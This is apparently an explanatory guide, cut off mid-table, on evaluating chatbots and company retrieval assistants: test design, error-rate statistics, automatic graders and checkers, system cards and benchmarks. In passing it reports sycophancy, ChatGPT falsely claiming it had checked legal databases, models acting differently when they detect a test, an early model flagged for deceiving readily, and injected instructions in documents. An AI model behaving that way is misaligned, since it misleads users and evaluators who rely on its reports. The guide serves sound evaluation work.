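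Saved notes may also reveal the user's opinions, which a sycophantic model tends to agree with. This can distort the common test of asking a model about things one already knows. Suppose a user tests two chatbots on 100 yes-or-no questions and is unknowingly wrong about 30 of them. The first chatbot always agrees with the user, so it gets 70 right but the user scores it at 100. The second gets 90 right, including 66 of the 70 that the user knows and 24 of the other 30. The user scores it lower, at 72, because they agree only on those 66 and on the 6 that both get wrong.

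A model's answer can also change with the wording of the question. Even GPT-4, the most consistent model in Jacomy and Borra's experiment, gave the same birth date for two randomly chosen wordings only about 70% of the time. The researchers had turned randomness down as far as they could, so small changes in wording, such as "day" instead of "date", probably caused most of the variation. Newer models may be more consistent, but a user who always phrases questions the same way would not discover this weakness.

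It isn't obvious what a user is getting to know. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the alternatives Chalmers considers, including the model itself and the hardware that runs it. If Chalmers is right, a user talks to a new entity in each new conversation, although it shares the model's tendencies and perhaps some saved notes.

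A related view is that a model plays a character, and that the conversation helps to determine which one. A chatbot that has spent an hour helping to write a con man's dialogue may answer the next factual question differently from one that has been checking a tax form. Developers try to train in a stable character, and users learn more about a model from long use when that training succeeds. Neither view establishes how much a particular model's answers vary between conversations, so people have to measure it.

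### Why many users do not make a reputation

Reputation is one of the best predictors of trust between people, according to a review cited in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025). The paper adds that people share little reputational information about AI systems.

Sharing more reports would help only if people could compare them. Two customers who praise the same travel agent support each other's reports. But when two people praise ChatGPT, one may have planned a holiday using a paid version with web search, while the other translated letters last year using a free version. Neither report is much evidence of whether today's free version can explain a tenancy agreement.

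How people use a model can also affect its results. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI system each made an assessment, and the system then combined the two. Doctors' accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Doctors from the two trials could have given very different accounts of how useful GPT-4 was.

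People can also use a model happily for years without noticing many of its errors. Suppose each user has received 200 answers, 20 of them wrong, and has checked ten chosen at random. Even if a check always reveals an error, about a third of these users (roughly 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) would have found none, and could honestly say that the chatbot had never been wrong when they checked.

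### Wrong ideas about what a model can do

Users can also be mistaken about a chatbot's basic abilities. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 WildChat conversations about Python programming. The researchers looked for requests that would make sense only if the chatbot could do something it couldn't, such as open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations.

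The researchers excluded 92 conversations that weren't mainly in English or about Python. In 50 of the other 408, or about 12%, at least two researchers agreed on a possible misconception. Users in 20 of these seemed to expect the chatbot to have web access. For instance, some gave it a link to a dataset. Four users asked it to run a program or give the program's output, and four referred to an earlier conversation. Another 14 wanted checks that can require running the program, such as making sure every error was removed.

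These counts are rough. Some users may have made a request just to see whether it would work, and three other researchers who reviewed a sample agreed only modestly with the labels. Many mistaken beliefs would also not show up in a request. At a workshop before the study, one researcher described a user who got a reply from a chatbot that a task would take several weeks, and who came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

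People may accept a model's false answers because they are wrong about what it can do. Magnus recounts that one of the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

Experience can also leave people with outdated beliefs. Many chatbots can now search the web and run programs, so someone who learned in 2023 that they couldn't may avoid tasks that would now work. Abilities also vary by subscription. OpenAI first offered a tool for running Python to paying subscribers who switched it on, and later made it a default feature.

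How models are described also affects what people believe about them. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 470 US adults either no video or a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how far models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. But people who saw the companion video trusted models' output less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). People can therefore attribute more mental capacities to a model without trusting its answers more.

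Nine months later, the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. The companion video again raised the ratings, but none of the videos changed how often people followed the system overall (about 75% of the time). The machine video made people more sensitive to contradictions. Those who saw it followed 87% of the consistent answers and 57% of the self-contradictory ones, compared with 85% and 62% across all groups. Participants answered soon after watching a single video, so the study can't show how years of advertising and news affect people.

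### What an operator can see

An operator can answer several of these questions without asking the model. It knows which tools it has connected, what its instructions say and what information it stores about each customer. O'Brien and colleagues could identify impossible requests because records of how the service called the model showed that the features those requests needed were off. The chatbot's users could not see these records.

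An operator can see many customers' conversations, subject to privacy rules, and can record the date, the model version and the documents behind each answer. By checking a sample of these conversations, it can build a record that scattered users can't. It can also ask the model the same question with and without saved notes, or with opposite opinions attached, to see whether the answer changes. Some developers let operators stay on a fixed version for a time, which keeps the record relevant for longer. But if the model's parameters are private, the operator may be unable to tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from the developer's filters.

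Customers benefit from this knowledge only if the operator shares it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest showing icons or a standard list of features beside the chat window, because a model's own description of its abilities may be wrong. They think showing which common features are missing may matter more, since people tend to overestimate what a chatbot can do.

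## Testing a model before depending on it

Before people start using an assistant, its operator can look for mistakes by asking it a set of questions and scoring its answers. Suppose a company wants an assistant to answer employees' questions about leave, expenses and pay from its policy documents. The model developer's test scores won't show how often this assistant will be wrong, because its answers also depend on the company's documents, search software and instructions. The company therefore has to test the complete service, as AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) recommends after trials with real applications.

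### The use and the errors that matter

The company first writes down who will use the assistant, what for, and what the consequences of each kind of mistake would be. If the assistant gets the limit for hotel meals wrong, someone loses a few pounds. If it gives the wrong notice period for parental leave, an employee may lose weeks of pay. If it needlessly refuses to answer, the employee has to call the personnel department. Because these consequences differ so much between services, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from Singapore's technology regulator, sets no universal pass mark.

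A test's scoring can account for how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal. For example, it can give one point for a right answer, subtract *k* points for a wrong one and give nothing for a refusal. An assistant that is right with probability *p* then gains *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points on average by answering, so answering raises its expected score only when *p* is above *k* ÷ (*k* + 1). That threshold is 80% if a wrong answer loses four points and 95% if it loses 19.

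*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) used a four-point penalty to compare three commercial products that answer questions using a customer's documents. Google's product gave the most right answers (96.8%), followed by OpenAI's (94.8%) and CustomGPT.ai's (86.6%), which refused to answer much more often. With the penalty, OpenAI's product came first. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product came last on both measures. With the penalty, though, the gap between its product and Google's could be due to chance.

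### Choosing the questions

The best test questions come from employees' emails to the personnel department, help-desk requests and searches of the company's website. The company should remove names but leave misspellings and missing details as they are. People who make up questions while reading a policy tend to borrow its wording, which makes the right passage easier for the search software to find.

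A random sample of real questions will include few of the rare ones where a wrong answer could do most harm, such as those about work visas or reporting harassment. The company has to add more of these and report their results separately, because the overall error rate can look acceptable even when the rate on rare questions is high. If the assistant gets 1% of 270 common questions wrong and 20% of 30 rare ones, the expected total is 2.7 + 6 = 8.7 errors in 300 questions, or only 2.9%. The separate figure for rare questions is still rough, since six errors in 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8% to 39%. With only five rare questions, an assistant with a true error rate of 20% would have a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting them all right.

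The test also needs questions that the documents don't answer. Do Rosario and colleagues included 18 of these in their 1,000 questions and asked each one three times. CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 16.7% of these trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and Google's in 98.1%. Across all the questions, each product was right 97% to 98% of the time when it answered. Eighteen questions are too few to show whether the first two products differ, but Google's clearly behaved differently. Of the 53 answers it gave to these questions, 33 were correct, presumably because the model had learned the facts in training. A model can't have learned a private company's leave rules that way, so an assistant with the same tendency would probably make them up.

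Old documents can cause errors too. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026), a test collection built around 80 invented company policies, includes a current and a superseded document for each policy. The company can run a similar test by asking about rules that changed recently and whose old versions are still in its files.

Finally, the company should set some questions aside for the final score. If staff adjust the assistant's instructions until it does well on certain questions, its score on them will be too high. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, suggests as a starting point using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and 20–30% for the final score. With 300 questions, that could leave only 60 for the final score, so a company that needs a precise figure will have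 to collect more.

### Deciding what counts as right and as grounded

People who read a model's answers before deciding what counts as correct tend to be lenient with fluent ones. The company should therefore first write down the correct answer to each question, the passage that supports it, and any exception the answer must mention. It should score correctness and groundedness separately. If the current policy lets employees carry five days of leave into the next year but last year's policy allowed ten, an answer of ten days based on last year's policy would be grounded but incorrect.

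| Assistant's answer | Right? | Does the cited document support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Five days", citing the current policy | Yes | Yes |
| "Ten days", citing last year's policy | No | Yes |
| "Five days", citing the expenses policy | Yes | No |
| "The policies don't say" | No | No document cited |

*LayerRAG-Bench* gives no credit for an answer based on an outdated document, and the company should probably do the same. The answer that cites the expenses policy is harmless this time, but the model may have guessed, or the search may have found the wrong page.

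Groundedness also needs more categories than yes and no. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) distinguishes between claims that a source supports, claims that go beyond it and claims that contradict it. An answer that adds "your manager will normally agree" goes beyond the policy, and the company has to decide whether that counts as an error.

When the assistant gets a question wrong, the company can check the passages the search returned. If the right passage is missing, the company needs to fix the search or the documents. If it is there, the fault lies in how the model used it. IMDA calls this component testing, as distinct from output testing, which treats the whole service as one unit.

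### How many questions are enough

A short test will often miss a low error rate. An assistant that errs 2% of the time gets 20 independent questions right with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a tester needs at least 149 questions, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%.

The same calculation shows how much a clean result proves. If *n* answers are all right, the highest error rate still compatible with them is the *p* for which

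(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model answers *n* test questions in a row correctly, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, because at any higher rate the chance of that result would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Questions, all answered correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Chance that an assistant with 2% errors gets this result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 78% |
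| 20 | 14% | 67% |
| 59 | 5% | 30% |
| 149 | 2% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.2% |

The row for 12 questions is close to a real case. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes a university's assistant for questions about academic policy, which passed all 12 of its end-to-end tests. Even if the tests had been a random sample of students' questions, the result would be compatible with an error rate of 22%. (The developers also ran 30 other queries designed to trip it up, and it failed some of them.)

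The usual formula for a margin of error can be very inaccurate for small tests. It multiplies the error rate by the success rate, so if a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives an error rate of 0%, plus or minus 0. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends methods designed for small samples. Statistical software includes these methods.

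All these figures hold only if the questions are independent and resemble what employees will ask. *LayerRAG-Bench* has 240 questions, with three differently worded ones about each policy, and counts them as 80 units of content. Likewise, the company learns less from ten questions about the same travel policy than from ten about different policies.

### Who scores the answers

People who know the policies should score at least part of the test, without knowing which version of the assistant produced each answer. Two people should score some answers independently, because their disagreements show where the rules are unclear. In *EJAI* (2026), a test of an assistant for questions about data centres and environmental justice, researchers agreed with each other on 88.6% of judgements about whether a source supported a claim.

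Scoring hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so many operators use an automatic grader, usually another language model that compares each answer with a reference answer or a source. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how a grader's mistakes distort the score. Suppose an assistant gets 960 of 1,000 answers right, and the grader rejects 5% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. It then rejects 48 right answers and 32 wrong ones, so the error rate looks like 8% when it is really 4%. The same grader would make a bad assistant look better than it is. If only 600 answers were right, it would reject 30 right answers and 320 wrong ones, so the error rate would look like 35% instead of 40%.

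If the company knows the grader's error rates, it can correct the score with

true accuracy = (*a* + *s* − 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* − 1)

Here *a* is the share of answers the grader accepts, *r* the share of right answers it accepts, and *s* the share of wrong answers it rejects. In the example, (0.92 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.96.

The company has to estimate *r* and *s* from answers that people have also scored, which adds a lot of uncertainty when errors are rare. If it uses 100 right and 100 wrong answers for this, the corrected accuracy of 96% has a margin of about 6 percentage points either way. If people instead scored 200 randomly chosen answers, the margin would be under 3 points. Checking all 80 answers that the grader rejected and a random 120 of the 920 it accepted would reduce the margin to about 2 points. For a fairly accurate assistant, a grader is therefore more useful for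 finding suspicious answers than for producing the final figure.

A grader's overall agreement with people can be misleading. In *EJAI*, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels on 90.0% of claims and GPT-6-Astra on 85.1%. But people marked only 9.5% of the claims as unsupported, so a grader that accepted every claim would have agreed with them about 90% of the time, roughly as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o marked far fewer claims as unsupported than people did (3.8%), and GPT-6-Astra marked more (13.5%). The company needs to know separately how many bad answers a grader catches and how many good ones it rejects.

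Graders also favour longer answers, their own answers, and answers with citations, even when the citations are invented, according to research cited in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when most of the examples in a grader's instructions were of acceptable answers, it accepted more answers than people did, by 29.5 percentage points on one set of questions and 19.5 on another. Using mostly examples of unacceptable answers had no matching effect. Using equal numbers of each removed the excess, but the grader still misjudged individual answers.

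### Automatic groundedness checkers

A groundedness checker compares an answer with its source, so it needs no reference answer. *GSAR* (2026) describes several common designs. One uses a small model, such as HHEM from the software company Vectara, trained on examples of supported and unsupported text to label the answer. RAGAS splits the answer into separate claims, uses a language model to check whether the source supports each one, and reports the share that it supports. Vectara's FaithJudge also uses a language model, but first gives it examples of unsupported statements that people have marked.

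*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) tested a method that doesn't require training a detector. A model calculates the probability of each sentence in the answer twice, once with the source and once without it. If the probability hardly changes, the sentence probably didn't come from the source. The method fails when a model could have produced a supported sentence from memory, or when an invented sentence fits the topic so well that the source makes it more probable.

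In 2025 the best checkers still made many mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared trained checkers and language models on four collections of summaries. The best averaged 77.4% on a measure that gives equal weight to the share of bad summaries caught and the share of good ones accepted. Guessing would score 50%. On the hardest collection, FaithJudge, which uses marked examples, scored 84.0%, while the best method without them scored 68.8%. But FaithJudge's examples were other summaries of the same articles, and a company with new questions may not have examples that similar. Some of the researchers work for Vectara.

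Results from 2026 vary widely. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trained a detector to check whole answers and used a language model to check individual claims. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared how newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, and people judged claims from AI search answers.

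| Checker | Unsupported items caught | Supported items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithJudge, difficult summaries (2025) | 81% | 13% |
| Trained detector, whole answers (2026) | 78% | 10% |
| Language model, single claims (2026) | 86% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, search claims (2026) | 98–100% | 5–9% |

The newest models did best, but they were tested on only 101 claims, all labelled by one person. On another person's sample, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the person considered supported. The detector for whole answers was the best of five that Mulakkayala and colleagues trained at that size, and one of the five didn't work at all.

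The share of flags that are correct depends on how common errors are. Mulakkayala and colleagues' claim checker examined claims from answers the detector had already flagged, so errors were relatively common. About 17% of the claims were unsupported, but only 40% of the checker's flags were correct. If 2% of the policy assistant's claims were unsupported and the checker made mistakes at the same rates, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. Staff would have to read about 16 flagged claims to find one real error, and would probably soon stop reading them.

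Short answers to factual questions, which make up much of what a policy assistant writes, are harder to check than summaries. In Bouke's comparison, the best checker was a language model. Its discrimination score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.853 on a collection that was mostly summaries and descriptions of data, and 0.714 on short factual answers. Bouke's own method scored at most 0.773 and 0.634, respectively. Bouke advises using this method to decide which answers people should review, not to block answers automatically.

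A checker can also penalise the right behaviour. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes 20 answers to questions the available documents only partly covered. RAGAS gave none of them full marks, not even the five in which the researcher had found no faults. It counts anything the source doesn't state as unsupported, including arithmetic, advice and the sentence "I don't have that information". A company that chose its assistant by this score would favour one that never admits when the documents lack an answer.

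Some of a checker's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the human labels. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous cases and wrong labels in the datasets researchers use to test checkers. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by a language model. In 22, the model had found a real error missing from the labels, and none of the 25 was clearly a false alarm. By the rule of three, up to about 12% of such cases could still be false alarms.

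### Varying the wording and repeating the run

Employees won't use the test's wording, so the company should ask some questions in several ways. "How much notice do I give for parental leave?" could become "having a baby in june when do i tell hr" or "I only have to give two weeks' notice for parental leave, right?" The last version also tests for sycophancy.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, May 2026) audits how much such changes affect results. Karmakar and Chatterjee collected 15 openly available models and based their main findings on ten that follow instructions. The models had between 1 and 7.6 billion parameters, which makes them very small compared with those behind the leading chatbots. Each answered 500 questions from each of five standard test collections, with five versions of the instructions.

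The largest effect came from the scoring. On one set of school science questions, five models averaged between 70% and 90% with four of the five prompts. The fifth prompt told them to reason step by step before giving a letter, and their scores fell to between 10% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program took the answer from the start of each reply, but these replies started with words such as "Let" or "First". When Karmakar and Chatterjee kept the same reasoning but had each model finish with a single letter, average accuracy rose from 14% to 81%. They could find and fix this fault because they had saved the full text of every reply.

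Accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording, and larger models were not reliably steadier. On a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative, the accuracy gap between the best and worst wording was 8 percentage points for Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and 50 points for Mistral-7B, with 7.2 billion. These comparisons left out the step-by-step version. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate link between size and steadiness. A model trained to reason at length had the widest gap, 92 points. It must have scored 8% or less with one wording, on a task where guessing gets about half right, so the scoring program probably couldn't read its answers.

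A test that used only one wording would also have been misleading about the models' stated confidence. On the hardest questions, the five main models got between 16% and 29% right but stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points higher. With one of the wordings, Mistral-7B almost never gave a usable confidence figure on three of the five collections. All the tasks had fixed answers to choose from, so the audit doesn't show how much wording affects free-text answers or the largest models. Its lesson about scoring applies to models of any size, so the company should read some of the failed answers before it blames the assistant.

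Running the same prompt several times shows how much the answers vary. The International Network notes that some variation remains even with random sampling turned off, for instance because of how the provider groups requests. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, a single run has a 20% chance of showing the error, and five runs have a 67% chance of showing it at least once.

Repeats don't replace new questions, though. If *m* runs of each of *n* questions have a correlation of *ρ* with each other, they are worth about

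*nm* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. For 100 questions asked three times with a correlation of 0.8, that is 300 ÷ 2.6, or about 115.

### Setting the threshold

The company should decide on its pass mark before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever the assistant achieves. It needs separate pass marks for different kinds of questions. It might accept a 5% error rate on questions about expense limits but want strong evidence that the rate is lower on questions about parental leave.

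The company can be 95% confident that the assistant's error rate is below 5% if it answers 59 questions without an error. But an assistant with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of passing this test. The company could instead ask 124 questions and allow up to two errors. An assistant with a 5% error rate would still have less than a 5% chance of passing, but one with a 1% error rate would pass 87% of the time.

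If the assistant fails the test, the company can still restrict it to subjects on which it passed, send parental leave questions straight to the personnel department, or have it show employees the relevant passage instead of a written answer. If the company changes the assistant's instructions and tests it again, it needs new questions. Even with new questions each time, an assistant with a 5% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing each test, and so about a 40% chance of passing at least one test in ten.

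### Recording the version and testing again

A test result applies only to the combination of model, settings, instructions, search software and documents that was tested. The company should record all of these, along with the date, the provider, the questions, the full answers and the grader. The provider matters because, as the International Network notes, different companies may run the same model with different limits or in a compressed form that works less well.

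A service's behaviour can change even when its model name, including the date, stays the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) is about such cases. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 services from ten providers over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. Nobody outside the providers could confirm these changes, and some may not have affected the quality of answers. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

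*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that operators treat a new model version like any other change to important software and block it until it passes a set of tests. For these tests, *RADE* (2026) suggests using both a fixed set of questions, to show what has changed, and a fresh set, to help detect an assistant that does well only on familiar questions.

With the fixed set, the company can count how many outcomes change between the old and new versions, for example from an answer to a refusal. Some outcomes would change even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites research in which the same version of a model gave different results on 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. The company should therefore run the old version twice first. If 9 of 300 outcomes differ between those runs and 30 differ with the new version, the update has probably changed something, and people should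 read those 30 answers. They should also rescore the others, because an answer can change from right to wrong without becoming a refusal.

Showing that one version makes more errors than another takes many questions. If each version answers a separate set, the number needed in each set is about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. For error rates of 5% and 8%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.1211 ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,060 questions for each version. Far fewer questions are needed if both versions answer the same ones. If the update corrects 1% of the answers and makes another 4% wrong, about 430 are enough. The comparison also needs reliable scoring, since *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic checkers misjudge the accuracy of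 some systems more than others.

Between updates, the company can have someone score a random sample of real answers each week. Complaints help, but employees complain only about the mistakes they notice. Suppose the company scores 50 answers a week and investigates whenever it finds four or more errors. With a 2% error rate, this rule will cause a false alarm about once a year. If the rate rises to 6%, the company has a 35% chance of noticing in any one week and an 82% chance within four weeks. It should also rerun the fixed questions whenever it changes the assistant's instructions or a major policy.

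### What the test can't reach

The upper bound from a clean test applies only to questions like those in the test. Employees who find the assistant useful may start asking it about their taxes, or pasting in an employment contract and asking whether to sign it. A sample of last year's questions could not have included these. Such uses will eventually show up in the weekly sample, so the person who scores it should also note any question outside the assistant's original purpose.

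Testing random requests can miss weaknesses that an attacker would find by searching for wording that works. Suppose one request in 10,000 would make the assistant reveal a colleague's salary. A test of 300 random requests would miss this 97% of the time, while someone who tried 10,000 requests with a simple program would have a 63% chance of success. An attacker might also hide instructions in a document that the assistant reads. Operators look for such weaknesses through *red teaming*, in which testers behave like attackers. Limiting which files the assistant can open is safer than relying on a good test result, because the assistant can't reveal a salary it can't look up.

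A model may also behave differently when a request looks like part of a test. The International Network advises evaluators to report any sign in the model's writing that it has noticed a test, but adds that a model may react to one without mentioning it. The company can reduce the risk by using real questions, sending them through the normal service and leaving out phrases such as "test question 14". It can then compare the results with its weekly samples. A clear difference would be a warning that the model may be treating the test differently, although it could also mean that the test questions were easier than real ones. If the results agree, the company has some evidence that its test didn't change the assistant's ordinary answers, but not that the assistant would behave well in a rare situation that neither set included.

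### A version for one person

Someone who wants a chatbot's help with one recurring task, such as understanding a tenancy agreement, can do a smaller test in an hour. They write 20 questions and look up the answers before asking the chatbot. About five should be questions where a mistake would be expensive, and two or three should have no answer in the document. They ask each question in a new conversation, with the document attached, and repeat a few in different words.

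A small test is more useful for ruling a chatbot out than for approving it. If the true error rate were 2%, a user would have only a 6% chance of seeing two or more errors in 20 answers, so a user who finds two has good reason to think the rate is higher. If all 20 answers are right, the rate could still be as high as 14%. That may be low enough for finding the right clause in the agreement, which the user will then read, but not for deciding when to give notice without reading the clause.

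The user can save the questions and ask them again when the chatbot's name or version changes, or after a few months if the chatbot doesn't show a name or version. They can also record the answers they check in everyday use. Two random checks a week would give about 100 results in a year. If all the answers checked were right, the upper bound on the error rate would fall to about 3%, provided the model and the kind of question had stayed the same.

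## Using developers' reports and outside evaluations

A company that has tested its assistant on hundreds of real questions can roughly estimate how often it gets such questions wrong, but other things are harder to check. The company can't look through the model's training data, which the developer rarely publishes, or inspect the developer's servers to see how well they protect customers' conversations. To be 95% confident that the model does something dangerous in fewer than one conversation in a million, it would need about three million conversations without an incident. It would also struggle to find out whether the model stays honest under pressure, for instance by admitting that it has failed at a task when it could claim success, because testers have to build situations that tempt the model to lie, and the model may recognise them as tests. Users and most operators therefore have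 to rely on what others report about these things.

In *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025) studied how users judge whether a language model meets standards such as privacy and fairness. They interviewed 12 users, drew 68 criteria from the interviews, and surveyed 379 people (the paper's introduction gives 348). On a scale from 1 to 100, participants rated privacy (87.3), safety (86.6) and security (86.0) as more important than performance (75.8), which is the easiest of the four to test.

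The researchers sort the criteria with a scheme economists use for goods. Users can check *search* criteria before use by reading a document, and *experience* criteria while they use the model. They can't check *credence* criteria, such as whether a model gives them a balanced range of views, even after using it. Anonymity counts as a search criterion because a provider's policy may promise it, but users can't tell from the policy whether the provider keeps that promise. One interviewee made this point about data deletion and wanted a certification label. A label helps only if its issuer has checked what users can't, but the same interviewee didn't know what an audit of an AI system involves or who controls it.

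### Choosing between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between two experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests, and their track records. An operator can look for the same kinds of evidence about developers, outside evaluators, and regulators.

Novices often can't follow a technical argument, but they can notice whether an expert answers objections. Goldman treats good answers as some evidence of expertise, although a practised debater can also give them. An operator could ask a developer about a specific criticism of its published results. A reply that explains how the developer ran the test is more useful than one that repeats the score.

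Agreement among sources adds evidence only if they reached their conclusions at least partly independently. Suppose a source endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, and a claim is as likely to be true as false. One endorsement raises the chance that the claim is true from 50% to 80%. A second, independent endorsement raises it to about 94%, but a source that copies the first leaves it at 80%. Ten news stories that repeat a score from a developer's launch announcement therefore add no evidence for the score beyond the announcement itself.

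Credentials show that other experts have examined someone. Doctors and accountants have licences, but people who test language models have no established equivalent. Some AI companies are certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how a company manages AI, not how often its model is right. A regulator's legal power to demand documents isn't evidence that its staff can interpret them.

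Developers sell the models they describe. Evaluators may take developers' money or need their permission to test the next model, and regulators may want to attract AI companies or to look tough on them. These interests don't make a claim false, but they do make a favourable claim less informative. For the same reason, a fault that a developer reports in its own model deserves more attention than a strength.

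Goldman argues that novices can sometimes use an expert's track record, because some claims become easy to check later, even for people who couldn't judge them when they were made. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will occur, but anyone can look at the sky on the predicted day. An operator can likewise write down what a supplier promises, such as a month's notice before any change to the model, and check whether the supplier does it.

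According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier safety commitments. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies for the institute, and that Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, so it has some interest in giving low grades, but readers can compare a company's old and new policies themselves instead of relying on the grades.

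### What system cards contain

Developers usually publish a *system card* with each major model, a report on the model's tests, abilities and known faults. A typical card describes the training in general terms, gives scores on tests of ability, and reports how well the model resists harmful requests. Cards for the most capable models also cover whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and whether it deceives people, cheats at tasks or detects when someone is testing it. Developers often also explain why they consider the model safe enough to release.

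The unfavourable parts of a developer's report can be the most useful. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, included a warning from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had tested an early version. Apollo advised against releasing that version because it deceived people so readily in the tests. Anthropic reported that it had since reduced the problem, but the evidence for this came mainly from its own tests. Readers of any system card should check whether outsiders tested the version that customers get.

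*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies publish about their main models. Most published test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to judge or repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model that has seen a question and its answer in training may recall the answer, so its score can overstate how well it answers new questions.

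A card also has to serve very different readers. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, ask whom each disclosure is for and what decision it should inform. Their example is Anthropic's threat intelligence reports, which help governments, security teams and other developers spot misuse. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a group that publishes recommendations on disclosure, and Allison-Hope advises it, so they are partly promoting its work, but their questions are still good ones to ask of system cards. An operator choosing a model for customer service needs error rates on similar questions, a list of known faults and notice of changes. A card with a hundred pages on weapons and cyberattacks may include little of this.

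### What behaviour specifications contain

A behaviour specification describes how a developer wants its model to act. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are the best-known examples. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also removed much of the detailed guidance on style. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

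Specifications help operators interpret a model's mistakes. If a model flatters customers and its specification rules out flattery, the training has failed and the developer has reason to fix it. If the specification allows flattery, the operator should expect it to continue. Such cases are harder to settle when the specification sets out general values, such as care, instead of detailed rules, because people can disagree about whether a particular reply showed care.

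A specification also contains no error rates. It can commit a developer to training for honesty, but a reader needs test results to learn how often the model is honest.

### Reading a benchmark score

A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Each score describes a model with particular settings, tools and numbers of attempts. If a model solves a task half the time and the rule counts the best of five attempts, the model will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), but a user who asks once will get a correct solution only half the time.

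The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
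|---|---|---|
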